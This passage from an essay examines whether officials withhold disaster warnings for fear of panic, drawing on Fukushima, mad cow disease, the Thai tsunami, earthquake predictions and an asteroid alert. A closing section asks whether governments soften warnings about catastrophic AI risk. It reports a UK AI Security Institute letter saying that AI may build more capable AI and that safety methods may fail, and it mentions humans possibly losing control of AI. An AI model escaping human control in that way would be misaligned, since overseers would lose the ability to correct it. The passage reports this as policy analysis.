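Takashi Onishi, the president of the Science Council of Japan, cited a national survey in which public confidence in scientists fell sharply after Fukushima and recovered only partly, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis*. The explosions in three reactor buildings would have damaged confidence even if officials had published everything immediately, so the survey can't show how much of the fall was due to secrecy. Some of the distrust also arose because many people mistakenly thought officials had the Nuclear Safety Commission's map of the plume during the accident and hid it. The commission had worked out that map by reasoning backwards from later measurements.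 Officials might have prevented the suspicion by publishing the forecasts they did have early and explaining their limits.

Distrust can make a later warning less effective. Clarke gives the example of the US Army's programme to destroy its chemical weapons. Army representatives had said that none of the chemicals could escape. After mustard gas and sarin did escape, they said nearby communities had not been in danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that residents might not believe the Army in a real emergency.

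Independent checks can restore some of the lost trust. Toshio Katsukawa, a fisheries researcher who advised the Japanese public on food safety, said the government regained some credibility when Greenpeace's radiation measurements around Fukushima matched the government's. He also found that most people accepted uncertainty if someone explained it carefully.

In a more controlled test, published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark different descriptions of a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine. Vague reassurance lowered trust in health authorities and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks increased trust but made people less willing to take it. Frankness can therefore discourage people from following official advice when the bad news is a reason to reject it. A flood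 warning is different because the bad news is the reason to leave.

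## Is panic the real reason for holding back?

Fear of panic is sometimes the real reason, but officials who hold back a warning often have several reasons at once. Wanting to prevent panic is easier to admit than wanting to avoid a lawsuit, because it sounds protective rather than selfish.

She may also honestly doubt that the danger is real, worry about local trade, tourism or the government's popularity, or work in an organisation that keeps most things secret out of habit. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings and how people respond to them. Mileti and Sorensen reported that officials are often afraid of being wrong, because a false alarm could embarrass them, cause panic or disrupt the economy for nothing. Scientists who detect a hazard have sometimes delayed telling emergency managers because they worried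 that the disaster might not happen.

Fear of blame can delay a warning as much as fear of panic can. Suppose an official cares only about her career, which a false alarm would damage by F and a missed disaster by M. If p is the chance of disaster, she warns when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed disaster would hurt her equally, she waits until disaster is more likely than not. If missing a disaster would be nine times worse for her, she still waits until the chance reaches 10%. In the earlier dam example, a manager who expected no panic and cared only about saving lives would have warned at 1%. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that anyone feared panic.

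### Telling the motives apart

Investigators can learn more by asking whether officials mentioned panic at the time, whether they also kept the information from other officials, and who stood to lose if it was disclosed.

A reason is more convincing if officials gave it before anyone knew the outcome, because they had less to excuse. Trump told Woodward during the pandemic that he wanted to avoid panic, whereas some explanations for withholding Fukushima's radiation forecasts came only after the public complained. But memos can contain excuses too, and "panic" can mean several things, including traffic, which is mostly what it meant in Sonoma County.

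Fear of public panic is a poor reason to keep information from mayors, hospitals or the police, who need it to prepare. If they aren't warned either, the cause is more likely to be confusion, secrecy or a wish to avoid blame. But an official who fears panic might still keep a forecast from colleagues because she expects them to leak it.

Asking who would have lost from disclosure can identify other motives, but it can't prove that anyone acted on them, because nearly every warning costs somebody money. It helps to check whether officials who had the same information and less to lose warned people.

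### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds because their feed contained animal protein. The government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By the time an official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form.

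Officials had worried about public alarm from the start. In July 1987 J. C. Suich, head of the agriculture ministry's Animal Health Division, warned a junior minister in a confidential memo that inaccurate press coverage might set off "hysterical demands" for immediate harsh action, according to The Independent's *'Alarmist' fears held up action on BSE*. The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE* adds that he thought this could alarm other countries and lead them to ban imports of British cattle. Officials preferred to acknowledge the disease and stress that they were investigating it thoroughly.

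So the worry about alarm came before the deaths and was not an excuse invented afterwards. But Suich feared that voters would demand drastic policies and that foreign buyers would stay away. These are political and commercial worries rather than a fear of mass panic. They are hard to separate here because he expected public alarm to cause the loss of trade.

Officials' sincere doubt about the danger also played a large part. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) says the government did not lie but believed the risk to humans was remote, so any strong public reaction looked like an overreaction. The Inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake.

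Doubt explains the early reassurance better than it explains what came later. The government did not hide the growing evidence that BSE might not behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. But the BSE Inquiry found that nobody told the public when the perceived likelihood of a risk to humans changed. Some official statements also failed to explain that beef was safe only if people followed the precautions, such as keeping certain cattle organs out of food, so listeners could easily conclude that BSE could not infect them.

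The government also failed to explain the possible risk to the people who had to carry out and enforce those precautions. Fear of public panic is a weak reason for that silence, and the silence did harm. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks the rule about removing spinal cord is pointless may not check for the last few centimetres. The Inquiry found that people had become less rigorous about the precautions because of the widespread belief that BSE could not threaten human life.

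Farmers and exporters had the most to lose from a scare. The Inquiry concluded that the ministry responsible for BSE did not have a policy of favouring them over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone are more critical in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*. They argue that policy was not genuinely precautionary and did not take proper account of the scientific evidence, and that a fundamental tension between the ministry's responsibilities for farming and for food handicapped policymaking. Both views could be right, because officials who deal with farmers every day may find reassuring evidence more persuasive without deciding to put farmers first.

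### Thailand before the tsunami

On 26 December 2004, Thailand's Meteorological Department learned of a powerful earthquake near Sumatra about an hour before the first waves reached the Thai coast. It issued no warning, and the tsunami killed nearly 5,400 people in Thailand, according to CBS News.

Sandman and Lanard (2005), in *Tsunami Risk Communication*, treat this as a clear example of the harm the panic myth can do. They quote a Financial Times article, published three days after the disaster, in which Sumalee Prachuab, a seismologist at the department, said it was "very difficult to know" whether an undersea earthquake would cause a tsunami. She added that if the department warned of one, "people will panic very much". She had a point about the science, because many undersea earthquakes cause no tsunami.

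But according to the Irish Examiner's *Thailand 'may have delayed warning to save tourist trade'*, Prachuab also said the department had to be cautious because the government's tourism agency thought false warnings would hurt tourism. In a report from the Thai newspaper The Nation, reproduced by Third World Network (2004), an unnamed official said the department had done nothing "because the tourist season was in full swing", the hotels were full, and the department could not have survived a lawsuit.

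Other statements conflict with this. *Warning rejected to protect tourism* (Rojanaphruk, 2004) quotes a source from the meeting who said officials had hesitated and then "didn't have a chance" to issue a warning. The department's chief, Suparerk, denied that tourism had come up in the discussion. He also said Thailand had not had a tsunami for more than 300 years and that his staff had no reason to expect one, according to The Irish Times' *Thai PM pledges probe on lack of tsunami alert*. Yet the department had handed out tsunami pamphlets around southern beach resorts several years earlier.

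Concern about tourism is therefore well documented, but its effect on the decision is not. Democracy Now!'s headline *Thailand Held Off Warning to Protect Tourism Industry* (2004) states the motive as fact, which goes further than the evidence. The unnamed officials' remarks are similar enough that some may come from the same person, and all of these explanations date from after the waves struck. No Asian country issued a warning that day, even though some had much less tourism to protect, so many officials evidently lacked the information or the means to warn anyone.

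Fear of blame fits most of the statements. In 1998 Smith Thammasaroj, then head of the Meteorological Department, warned of a possible tsunami. According to *2004*, a book chapter on the disaster, villagers fled into the hills, some had traffic accidents on the way, and tourists checked out of their hotels. No tsunami came, and angry tourism executives and officials forced him to retire. His successors had good reason to think that a false alarm could end a career. The Financial Times reported that they feared being accused of "spreading panic". An official can fear that accusation even if she expects the public to stay calm.

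Legal liability is easier to document as a motive for what happened next. The government brought Smith back to lead the investigation. In The Nation's *Tsunami blame report to be buried*, he said he would conceal the findings because some 60 relatives of Western victims might use them to sue. He did not mention panic. He also said relatives could sue whether officials had missed the danger or had noticed it and kept quiet.

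Even an official who cared only about tourism had a poor reason to stay silent. Sandman and Lanard point out that tourists still flock to Hawaii and Florida despite false alarms there. A needless evacuation might hurt business for a few days, but a tsunami without a warning does far more damage.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

People who have fled twice for nothing may sensibly stay at home the third time. This cry-wolf effect is the most respectable reason for holding back a warning, because an official can believe in it without thinking badly of the public or trying to protect herself.

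Tornadoes are a good test because about 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after allowing for other factors.

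Lim and colleagues found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they took protective action. People thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

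Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, since people may overstate how readily they take shelter. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a siren, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways their analysis missed. It is also less clear how the local false-alarm ratio would change residents' behaviour if they don't know what it is, although they could learn to ignore sirens without keeping count. Still, the casualty figures are strong enough that forecasters should take the effect seriously.

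Mileti and Sorensen counted the cry-wolf effect among the myths about warnings, but they thought false alarms would do harm if they were frequent, unexplained and burdensome to respond to. If officials explain what went wrong, a false alarm may even teach people about the hazard. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, add that people will eventually ignore sirens that keep malfunctioning without explanation.

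Mileti and Sorensen's view may be consistent with the tornado data, which do not separate explained false alarms from unexplained ones. One of their main examples is that the public tolerated hurricane evacuation warnings even though about 70% were false alarms. This supports their view less than it seems to, because people can tolerate false alarms and still become a little less likely to leave after each one.

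A cry-wolf effect would also have to be very large to justify much delay. In the dam example, suppose a false alarm would cut the share of people saved by the next warning from 50% to 45%, and the town has a one-in-ten chance of ever needing that warning. With 1,000 people below the dam, a false alarm would lead to five more deaths on average. This raises the manager's threshold for issuing a warning from 1% to about 2%, far below the 21% she reached when she thought panic was as likely as not.

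Simmons and Sutter's results do not support withholding more tornado warnings either. They found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, so forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by issuing more or fewer warnings. More precise warnings are a better remedy, and they would also save time. Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide tornado warnings from 1996 to 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*.

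In Thailand, the 1998 false alarm may have had its worst effect on officials. Villagers showed little sign of having tired of tsunami warnings by 2004, but the officials who could have issued one had seen what happened to Smith.

### Can withholding be right?

Officials can most easily justify withholding news when the news itself would do the harm and they are using the delay to prevent it, as when a regulator stays quiet about a bank while arranging to guarantee its deposits. Officials may also need time to check the facts. Mileti and Sorensen accept this as a valid reason to delay, but conclude that officials who are still in doubt should warn. Disclosure can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If BSE had been as harmless to humans as officials believed, a scare could have needlessly ruined farmers.

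But people have a claim to decide which risks they take. In 1990, one family might have given up beef to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal disease, because they didn't mind eating chicken instead, while another might have kept eating it. An official who compares the total harm to consumers with the total harm to farmers can't make the right choice for both families. If she withholds the warning, she also makes consumers bear a risk they don't know about so that farmers can avoid a loss.

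This claim is weaker when one person's choice endangers others, as in a shadow evacuation, but officials can usually manage the traffic without keeping drivers ignorant.

Concealment can also damage trust. The BSE Inquiry found that the public felt betrayed in March 1996 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. Mileti and Peek warn that people who suspect they are not hearing the whole truth may stop believing later messages from the same source. An official who is sure of keeping the secret could ignore this argument. The argument that people are entitled to decide for themselves would still apply, because the family eating beef loses its choice even if it never finds out.

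Officials are also poor judges of their own reasons for secrecy. Smith decided whether to publish findings that could have cost his government billions of baht. An official who wants to hold back a warning could write down her reason and a deadline for publishing it, and show both to someone who would lose nothing from disclosure. In an emergency, this might take only a phone call, and it would leave a record of whether she had really feared panic.

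## Do the findings apply to slow or unprecedented threats?

Two of the findings probably apply. People who have had months of warning have not stampeded, and many have done little to prepare. But a long warning also leaves time for costly precautions, such as closing schools or refusing mortgages, and officials can reasonably worry about those. Researchers know least about worldwide dangers that individual households could do little about.

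Most research on panic concerns dangers that lasted minutes or days and threatened one building, town or coast. A threat that may be years away can hardly meet Quarantelli's conditions for panic flight, because nobody can see an escape route closing. Fear of a stampede is therefore an even weaker reason for officials to keep quiet about a slow danger than about a failing dam.

### How timing changes a warning

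In February 1976, American scientists reported that the ground had risen by about 25 centimetres along part of the San Andreas fault, north of Los Angeles. The uplift might have been an early sign of a great earthquake, but nobody could say when one would come. Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980), in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, used the case to study how people live with such a warning.

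They distinguished the lead time, the delay before the danger begins, from the time window, the period in which the disaster could strike. A dam that may fail at any moment before morning has no lead time and a window of one night. The uplift also had no lead time, but its window had no end. People often confuse the two. When the scientist Whitcomb announced in April 1976 that an earthquake could come at any time in the next year, many people thought he meant the following April. A family that made this mistake would have relaxed for most of the dangerous period.

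A long window also changes which precautions make sense. As an invented example, suppose a city has a 10% chance of a great earthquake over ten years, spread evenly. The chance on any one day is about 1 in 36,500. A family can bolt its bookcases to the wall in an afternoon and be protected for ten years, but it would have to sleep outdoors for 3,650 nights to get the same protection. People who stop worrying after a few weeks are therefore not necessarily underreacting, unless they never bolt their bookcases.

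Officials have worried about the economy too. *Earthquake Prediction Response and Options for Public Policy* (Mileti, Hutton and Sorensen, 1981) lists the harms a prediction might do years before the earthquake. Insurers might stop selling cover, banks might stop lending, house prices and construction might fall, and towns might lose tax revenue and have to cut services. Some people wished scientists could predict earthquakes only a day or two ahead, which would leave too little time for these losses but also too little time to strengthen buildings.

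These fears are more reasonable than the fear of stampedes, although Mileti and colleagues drew much of their evidence from asking people how they would respond to an imaginary prediction. But some of the losses would occur even without a warning. A house that is likely to collapse is worth less than the neighbours think, and hiding the prediction only passes the loss to whoever buys the house next.

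### The earthquake that Iben Browning predicted

The drawbacks of a long warning became clear in 1990. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, had said that tidal forces had a 50% chance of setting off a large earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December. Great earthquakes had struck the area in 1811 and 1812. Nearly all seismologists rejected his prediction, but newspapers began reporting it a year before that date, so people had plenty of time to act on it.

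*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reports that Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. One company received about 2,000 applications a day before the predicted date and about 50 a day afterwards. School closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home. The Peabody Hotel in Memphis, normally full at that time of year, was about 15% full. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* reports that supermarkets sold out of bottled water, candles and torch batteries.

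Spence and colleagues used the words "panic" and "hysteria" to describe frightened callers and the public mood, and they reported no stampede. Many people left the region. One family from Marked Tree, Arkansas, went to Nashville for safety, and their house burned down while they were away. Meanwhile, tourists and journalists from more than 200 news organisations travelled towards the supposed danger, crowding into New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

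People mostly took orderly precautions, which Spence and colleagues estimated cost many tens of millions of dollars. Insurance was a sensible purchase for anyone who kept renewing it, because seismologists already thought the area had about an even chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 to 30 years. Closing a school for one Monday, however, was useful only if Browning had the date right.

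Many schools closed because their state funding depended on attendance and they expected parents to keep children at home. Each head teacher may have acted sensibly, but the closures seemed to confirm the prediction and gave other parents a reason to keep their children at home. A warning about a date months away leaves time for this kind of feedback, unlike a warning about the next ten minutes.

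Scientists could have acted sooner to interrupt the alarm over Browning's earthquake prediction. Many seismologists ignored him because they didn't want to dignify his claims. An expert panel published a thorough rebuttal on 18 October, nearly five months after regional emergency planners had asked for one, and schools kept announcing closures even then. Emergency agencies were handing out earthquake guides without saying that the prediction was baseless. Only Memphis State University routinely enclosed a rebuttal. Spence and colleagues had the subjective impression, as they called it, that this made people around Memphis calmer, but the city's hotels still emptied.

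In L'Aquila, officials answered an amateur's predictions with reassurance that the science did not support. In Missouri, scientists had good grounds for reassuring people about 3 December but were slow to do it. They could have said that Browning's date had no scientific basis and that it was still a good idea to bolt down the water heater.

The failed prediction had mixed effects on people's beliefs. The sociologist John Farley surveyed residents of the St Louis, Cape Girardeau and Sikeston areas four times, the Southeast Missourian (1998) reported. The share who thought a damaging earthquake was very likely within 10 to 15 years fell from 51% in October 1990 to 34.6% the following February. Some may have felt that experts had raised a false alarm, but news coverage had also dropped sharply, and people may have just stopped thinking about earthquakes. A county emergency manager said many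 residents had let their emergency kits deteriorate, although he and a state official thought public agencies were better prepared than before.

In *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, Major and Atwood found that some people rated the news coverage as more believable after the predicted date had passed, while others rated it as less believable. People who became less willing to believe predictions like Browning's had learned something useful.

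### Nearly three years under a warning

Southern California is a better test of how people respond to a long wait, because scientists rather than an amateur had raised the alarm and no date ever came that ended it. Turner and colleagues interviewed residents of Los Angeles County repeatedly between early 1977 and late 1978. They considered whether the waiting might make people lose their sense of urgency, decide that the whole alarm was false, become so anxious that they denied the danger, or turn on scientists and officials.

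Of the expected effects, only the loss of urgency appeared. The share of people who expected a damaging earthquake within a year fell from more than 40% in the first interviews to 36% by the end of 1978. Awareness of the uplift held steady, even though the news mentioned it only occasionally. Suspicion that scientists and officials were hiding something did not grow.

Among people who remembered a failed or withdrawn earthquake prediction, the share with a high level of preparation rose from 54.5% to 76.3%, compared with a rise from 51.4% to 67.1% among everyone else. If false alarms had put people off preparing, this group should have been the most likely to stop. Turner and colleagues cautioned that people may have been preparing for emergencies in general, perhaps after a national television programme on surviving disasters. People who remember old predictions may also be more interested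 in earthquakes to begin with.

The interviews began a year after the announcement, so they did not capture what happened right after it. The warning also required little action from anyone, so the study is a weak test of false alarms that make people leave their homes.

### Japan's two earthquake advisories

The Japanese government has since created a warning system for this kind of uncertainty. Two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck nearby. The authorities now issue an advisory when an earthquake of about magnitude 7 occurs in certain zones, because a much larger one sometimes follows within a week.

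Japanese authorities issued the first megaquake advisory on 8 August 2024, for the Nankai Trough, which runs along Japan's Pacific coast. The government asked people to carry on with daily life for about a week while checking their preparations and staying ready to leave. Ehime Prefecture's *Requests Following the Hyuganada Sea Earthquake and Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory* (2024) told residents that the risk was higher than usual but that an earthquake would not necessarily come soon. The second advisory, for the seas off Hokkaido and north-eastern Japan, came at 2 a.m. on 9 December 2025, after a strong earthquake off Aomori.

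Yasumoto (2026) compared online surveys of 9,400 people in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題*, a paper on how residents responded. The surveys began within a day or so of each advisory. The figures for checking supplies and furniture cover only people who had heard the advisory, and the December figures are provisional.

| | August 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the advisory (whole country) | 80.9% | 59.1% |
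| Checked supplies (whole country) | 16.4% | 17.5% |
| Checked supplies (areas that most needed to prepare) | 21.3% | 27.7% |
| Checked that furniture was secure (same areas) | 8.6% | 16.1% |

Most people did not take even these simple steps. In another University of Tokyo survey, of 5,600 people in the Nankai area, 21% took no action, according to Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024). Ohtani and Hayashi, in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, put the figure at 25% and concluded that the advisory had little effect on preparation.

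The advisory widened the gap between prepared and unprepared households, because people who were already prepared did the most in response. When Yasumoto surveyed the country again in November 2024, 34.9% of those in the Nankai area who had already stored water for a disaster said they had bought more after the advisory, compared with 10.3% of those who had stored none. Fewer than 4% of people with unsecured furniture had secured any of it.

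These answers showed little sign of the hoarding the government had warned against. Nationwide, 17.3% of those who had heard the advisory bought water, and more than half of the buyers bought enough for three days or less, although even small purchases can empty shelves.

Travel suffered more. The first advisory came just before the Bon holiday, when many Japanese people visit their families. Of the 598 people who had trips planned for that week, 36.1% changed or cancelled them. The figure was 38.1% for trips to prefectures with areas at risk and 32.4% for trips elsewhere, so many people changed plans to visit places outside the danger area. Jiji Press gave a much lower figure of 2.1%, but most people in any survey have no trip to cancel. Hotel owners lost money that week, and such losses can occur without panic.

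It is harder to say whether people underreacted. When the advisory ended, Hyogo Prefecture thanked residents for their calm and reminded them that a great Nankai earthquake still had a 70–80% chance of occurring within 30 years. Spread evenly over that period, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 each week. Even if the August earthquake had made the danger five times greater, a figure chosen only for illustration, 199 out of 200 such weeks would pass without a great earthquake. Carrying on as usual was a fair response to that week's extra risk, but anyone who left a heavy bookcase loose above a bed was underreacting to the risk over 30 years.

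The wording may have contributed to the inaction. About a quarter of the people who had heard the government's requests weren't sure what to do, and about three in ten wondered whether it was all right to live as usual. Naoya Sekiya of the University of Tokyo told Jiji Press that the permission to carry on may have come across more strongly than the call for care. Takeshi Sagiya, a professor at Nagoya University, told The Japan Times (2024) that he had doubted the system from the start. He and other experts also worried about concentrating on one region. The government had done so before the 1995 earthquake that devastated Kobe, a city outside the region it was watching.

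Rates of preparation were slightly higher in December 2025, but this is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect. The second advisory covered a different part of the country, where people had just felt violent shaking. Only 1.2% of those who had heard the advisory changed their travel or leisure plans, though fewer people would have had trips booked in early December.

### Computer failures and an asteroid

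Two other public alerts are better evidence about officials than about the public. Before 2000, John Koskinen, who chaired the US president's commission on preparing computers for the new date, said that as systems proved sound, "overreaction becomes one of the biggest remaining problems". Clarke, who quotes him, gives no figures for how much cash people withdrew or food they stored. There was no general run on the banks, but the computers mostly worked, so nobody found out how people would have responded to a week without cash machines.

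The year 2000 computer problem also shows that keeping people's trust is much harder when a threat is slow. Engineers had years to repair the faults, and where they succeeded, the warnings looked exaggerated. When people prevent a disaster altogether, they may see only how much they spent, whereas a hurricane still arrives after a town evacuates, so residents can see that the warning was not a false alarm.

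In early 2025 space agencies published the odds that an asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032, almost eight years later. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, roughly three times the width of the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact at 1.3%. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reports that the chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. By 24 February it was 0.004%.

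Astronomers expect the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then suddenly fall, even though this looks like a blunder. They know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a narrow strip of space on the day it could hit. If the strip is 100 times as long as Earth is wide and Earth lies inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations cut the strip to a third of that length and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations leave Earth outside, it drops to nearly zero.

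IAWN (2025) told its members on 4 February that the impact probability was likely to fall below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, or astronomers would already have changed it. When the estimate was 1.3%, the chance that it would ever reach 20% was therefore at most 6.5%. A reader who knew this would have been less alarmed when the estimate rose and less likely to think afterwards that the astronomers had been wrong.

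The agencies updated the odds publicly, as Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* noted. The Space Review described growing attention and even some alarm, and people online asked whether the risk was high enough for someone to act. This evidence is anecdotal, and the test was easy because nobody in the possible impact zone, which included parts of South America and Africa, had any reason to leave home in February 2025. The episode is still a useful precedent for publishing small, changing probabilities of a terrible event, because the agencies did not wait for certainty and no obvious disorder followed.

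### When there is nowhere to go

In each of these cases, people could believe that the danger would miss them, that it would soon pass, or that they could do something about it. A family in Los Angeles could store water, and one in Missouri could drive to Nashville. Nobody can escape a danger to the whole world by driving away, which makes a stampede less likely because there is no exit to compete for. This conclusion is inferred from the theory of panic flight, and researchers have not observed it.

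Despair is a more plausible worry than panic. Some people in Hawaii became fatalistic during the false missile alert, and in experiments, frightening messages work better when they include something people can do. But the alert and the experiments were brief. Turner and colleagues found no build-up of anxiety over two years, but they studied people who could at least prepare for an earthquake. None of this shows how people would feel after ten years of hearing about a danger they could not reduce.

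Insurance and investing would also work differently. An insurer can cover an earthquake in Missouri because its customers in other states keep paying premiums, but it can't spread a loss that falls on every customer at once. Investors might sell long before anything happened, or they might ignore the danger because nobody would be left to profit from having predicted it. The panic research doesn't help much in predicting which they would do.

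If households can do nothing by themselves, the useful response is collective. People can't deflect an asteroid, but they can vote for a government that will pay for the telescopes and spacecraft. An official who judged a warning only by what families could do at home would conclude that it was pointless. She might also see the public's political demands as the overreaction she was trying to prevent, like the official who feared "hysterical demands" over mad cow disease.

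Governments already send households advice about dangers with no predicted date. In November 2024, Sweden began posting a booklet on preparing for crisis or war to every home. The number of deliveries doesn't measure the booklet's effect. Before the date Browning predicted for an earthquake, a Red Cross chapter in the St Louis area nearly ran out of its 230,000 earthquake guides, which showed that people wanted information but not that they had followed it. To measure a booklet's effect, researchers would have to ask the same households about their stored water, their worries and their trust in the government before it arrived, a month later, and again after several years without a crisis.

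## Do governments soften warnings about AI catastrophe?

Some officials talk mildly about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause or enable harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. But there is very little direct evidence that they do so to prevent panic. By late 2026 several leaders were warning bluntly about the risk, which counts against the idea that governments in general keep quiet.

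To establish that an official softened a warning for fear of alarming the public, there must be evidence that she told the public less than she knew or believed, and a document, testimony or her own words must give that fear as the reason. A mild statement is evidence of neither, because an official who thinks the danger is remote will sound much like one who is hiding her worry. Donald Trump's interviews with Bob Woodward about Covid-19 supplied both kinds of evidence.

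Evidence that officials held back warnings often comes out late. Newspapers reported on the Japanese science ministry's internal document about withholding radiation forecasts the year after the Fukushima accident. So the fact that no similar document about AI has become public is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Sunak's advice not to lose sleep

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke about the risk of human extinction from AI on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Then he told people it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and said he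 didn't want to be alarmist.

That last remark comes close to giving fear of alarming people as a reason, but a speaker may avoid alarmism because exaggeration is inaccurate. Sunak immediately added that some experts thought the danger would never arise, which suggests he was more concerned about accuracy than about causing panic. He also published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) thought "Dr Doom" was an apt nickname for him at certain points in the speech.

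Sunak's promise of safety was harder to defend. He spoke three times of "peace of mind", twice adding that "we will keep you safe". Yet he also said that developers didn't always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". A government that didn't fully understand the technology couldn't be sure of keeping people safe from it, so this part of the speech was over-reassuring.

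Sunak's promise probably did less harm than the reassurance at L'Aquila, where people gave up a precaution that could have saved them. Worry alone would not have protected anyone from AI, but people could have pressed for stricter laws, and those who believed him had less reason to. He said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate.

### What US officials say

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The American and British AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names that year.

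In September 2026, as employees of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns that AI could cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. He was worried instead about losing to China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that a few days later he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

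If Trump meant what he said, he did not believe the warnings and so had nothing to soften. His record on Covid-19 is a reason not to take his public words as proof of what he believes, but there is no recording of him saying anything graver about AI in private.

Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) reported that Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic, had caused days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. The story relies on unnamed insiders. Even if it is accurate, alarm about one model does not show that officials believe AI could wipe out humanity, and it would not explain why anyone spoke mildly in public.

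Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closest to stating a fear of panic. "But we don't need everybody to panic right now," he said, in remarks that ABC News carried alongside Trump's. He also called the issue a top priority, called for "some guardrails" and wanted industry leaders to meet quickly. He didn't say he was holding anything back. He may have meant hasty legislation by "panic", since he also worried about losing America's edge over China.

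Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to AI alarmism without solutions (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). But he also said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. He evidently thought there might be something to warn about, so his complaint doesn't show that he dismissed the danger.

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could make it harder for the centre to publish bad news, but it isn't evidence that anyone has suppressed a finding.

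### A letter that Britain published

The British government was much blunter by then. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs parts of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said how far this would go was "highly uncertain", including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

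According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham told the MPs that he would publish the letter that afternoon. Japanese officials took weeks to publish most of their radiation forecasts, partly because they thought uncertain information would confuse people. The British letter was at least as uncertain, but it came out within about a day of arriving.

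The public can't know what else the institute has told ministers in private. But Burnham passed on a frightening assessment from his own experts without telling people not to worry. Two days later his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

Burnham also called for a deal among the G20 countries in 2027. Its core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans always keep control of AI systems. In September, Narayan had urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

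### Other governments and the scientific panels

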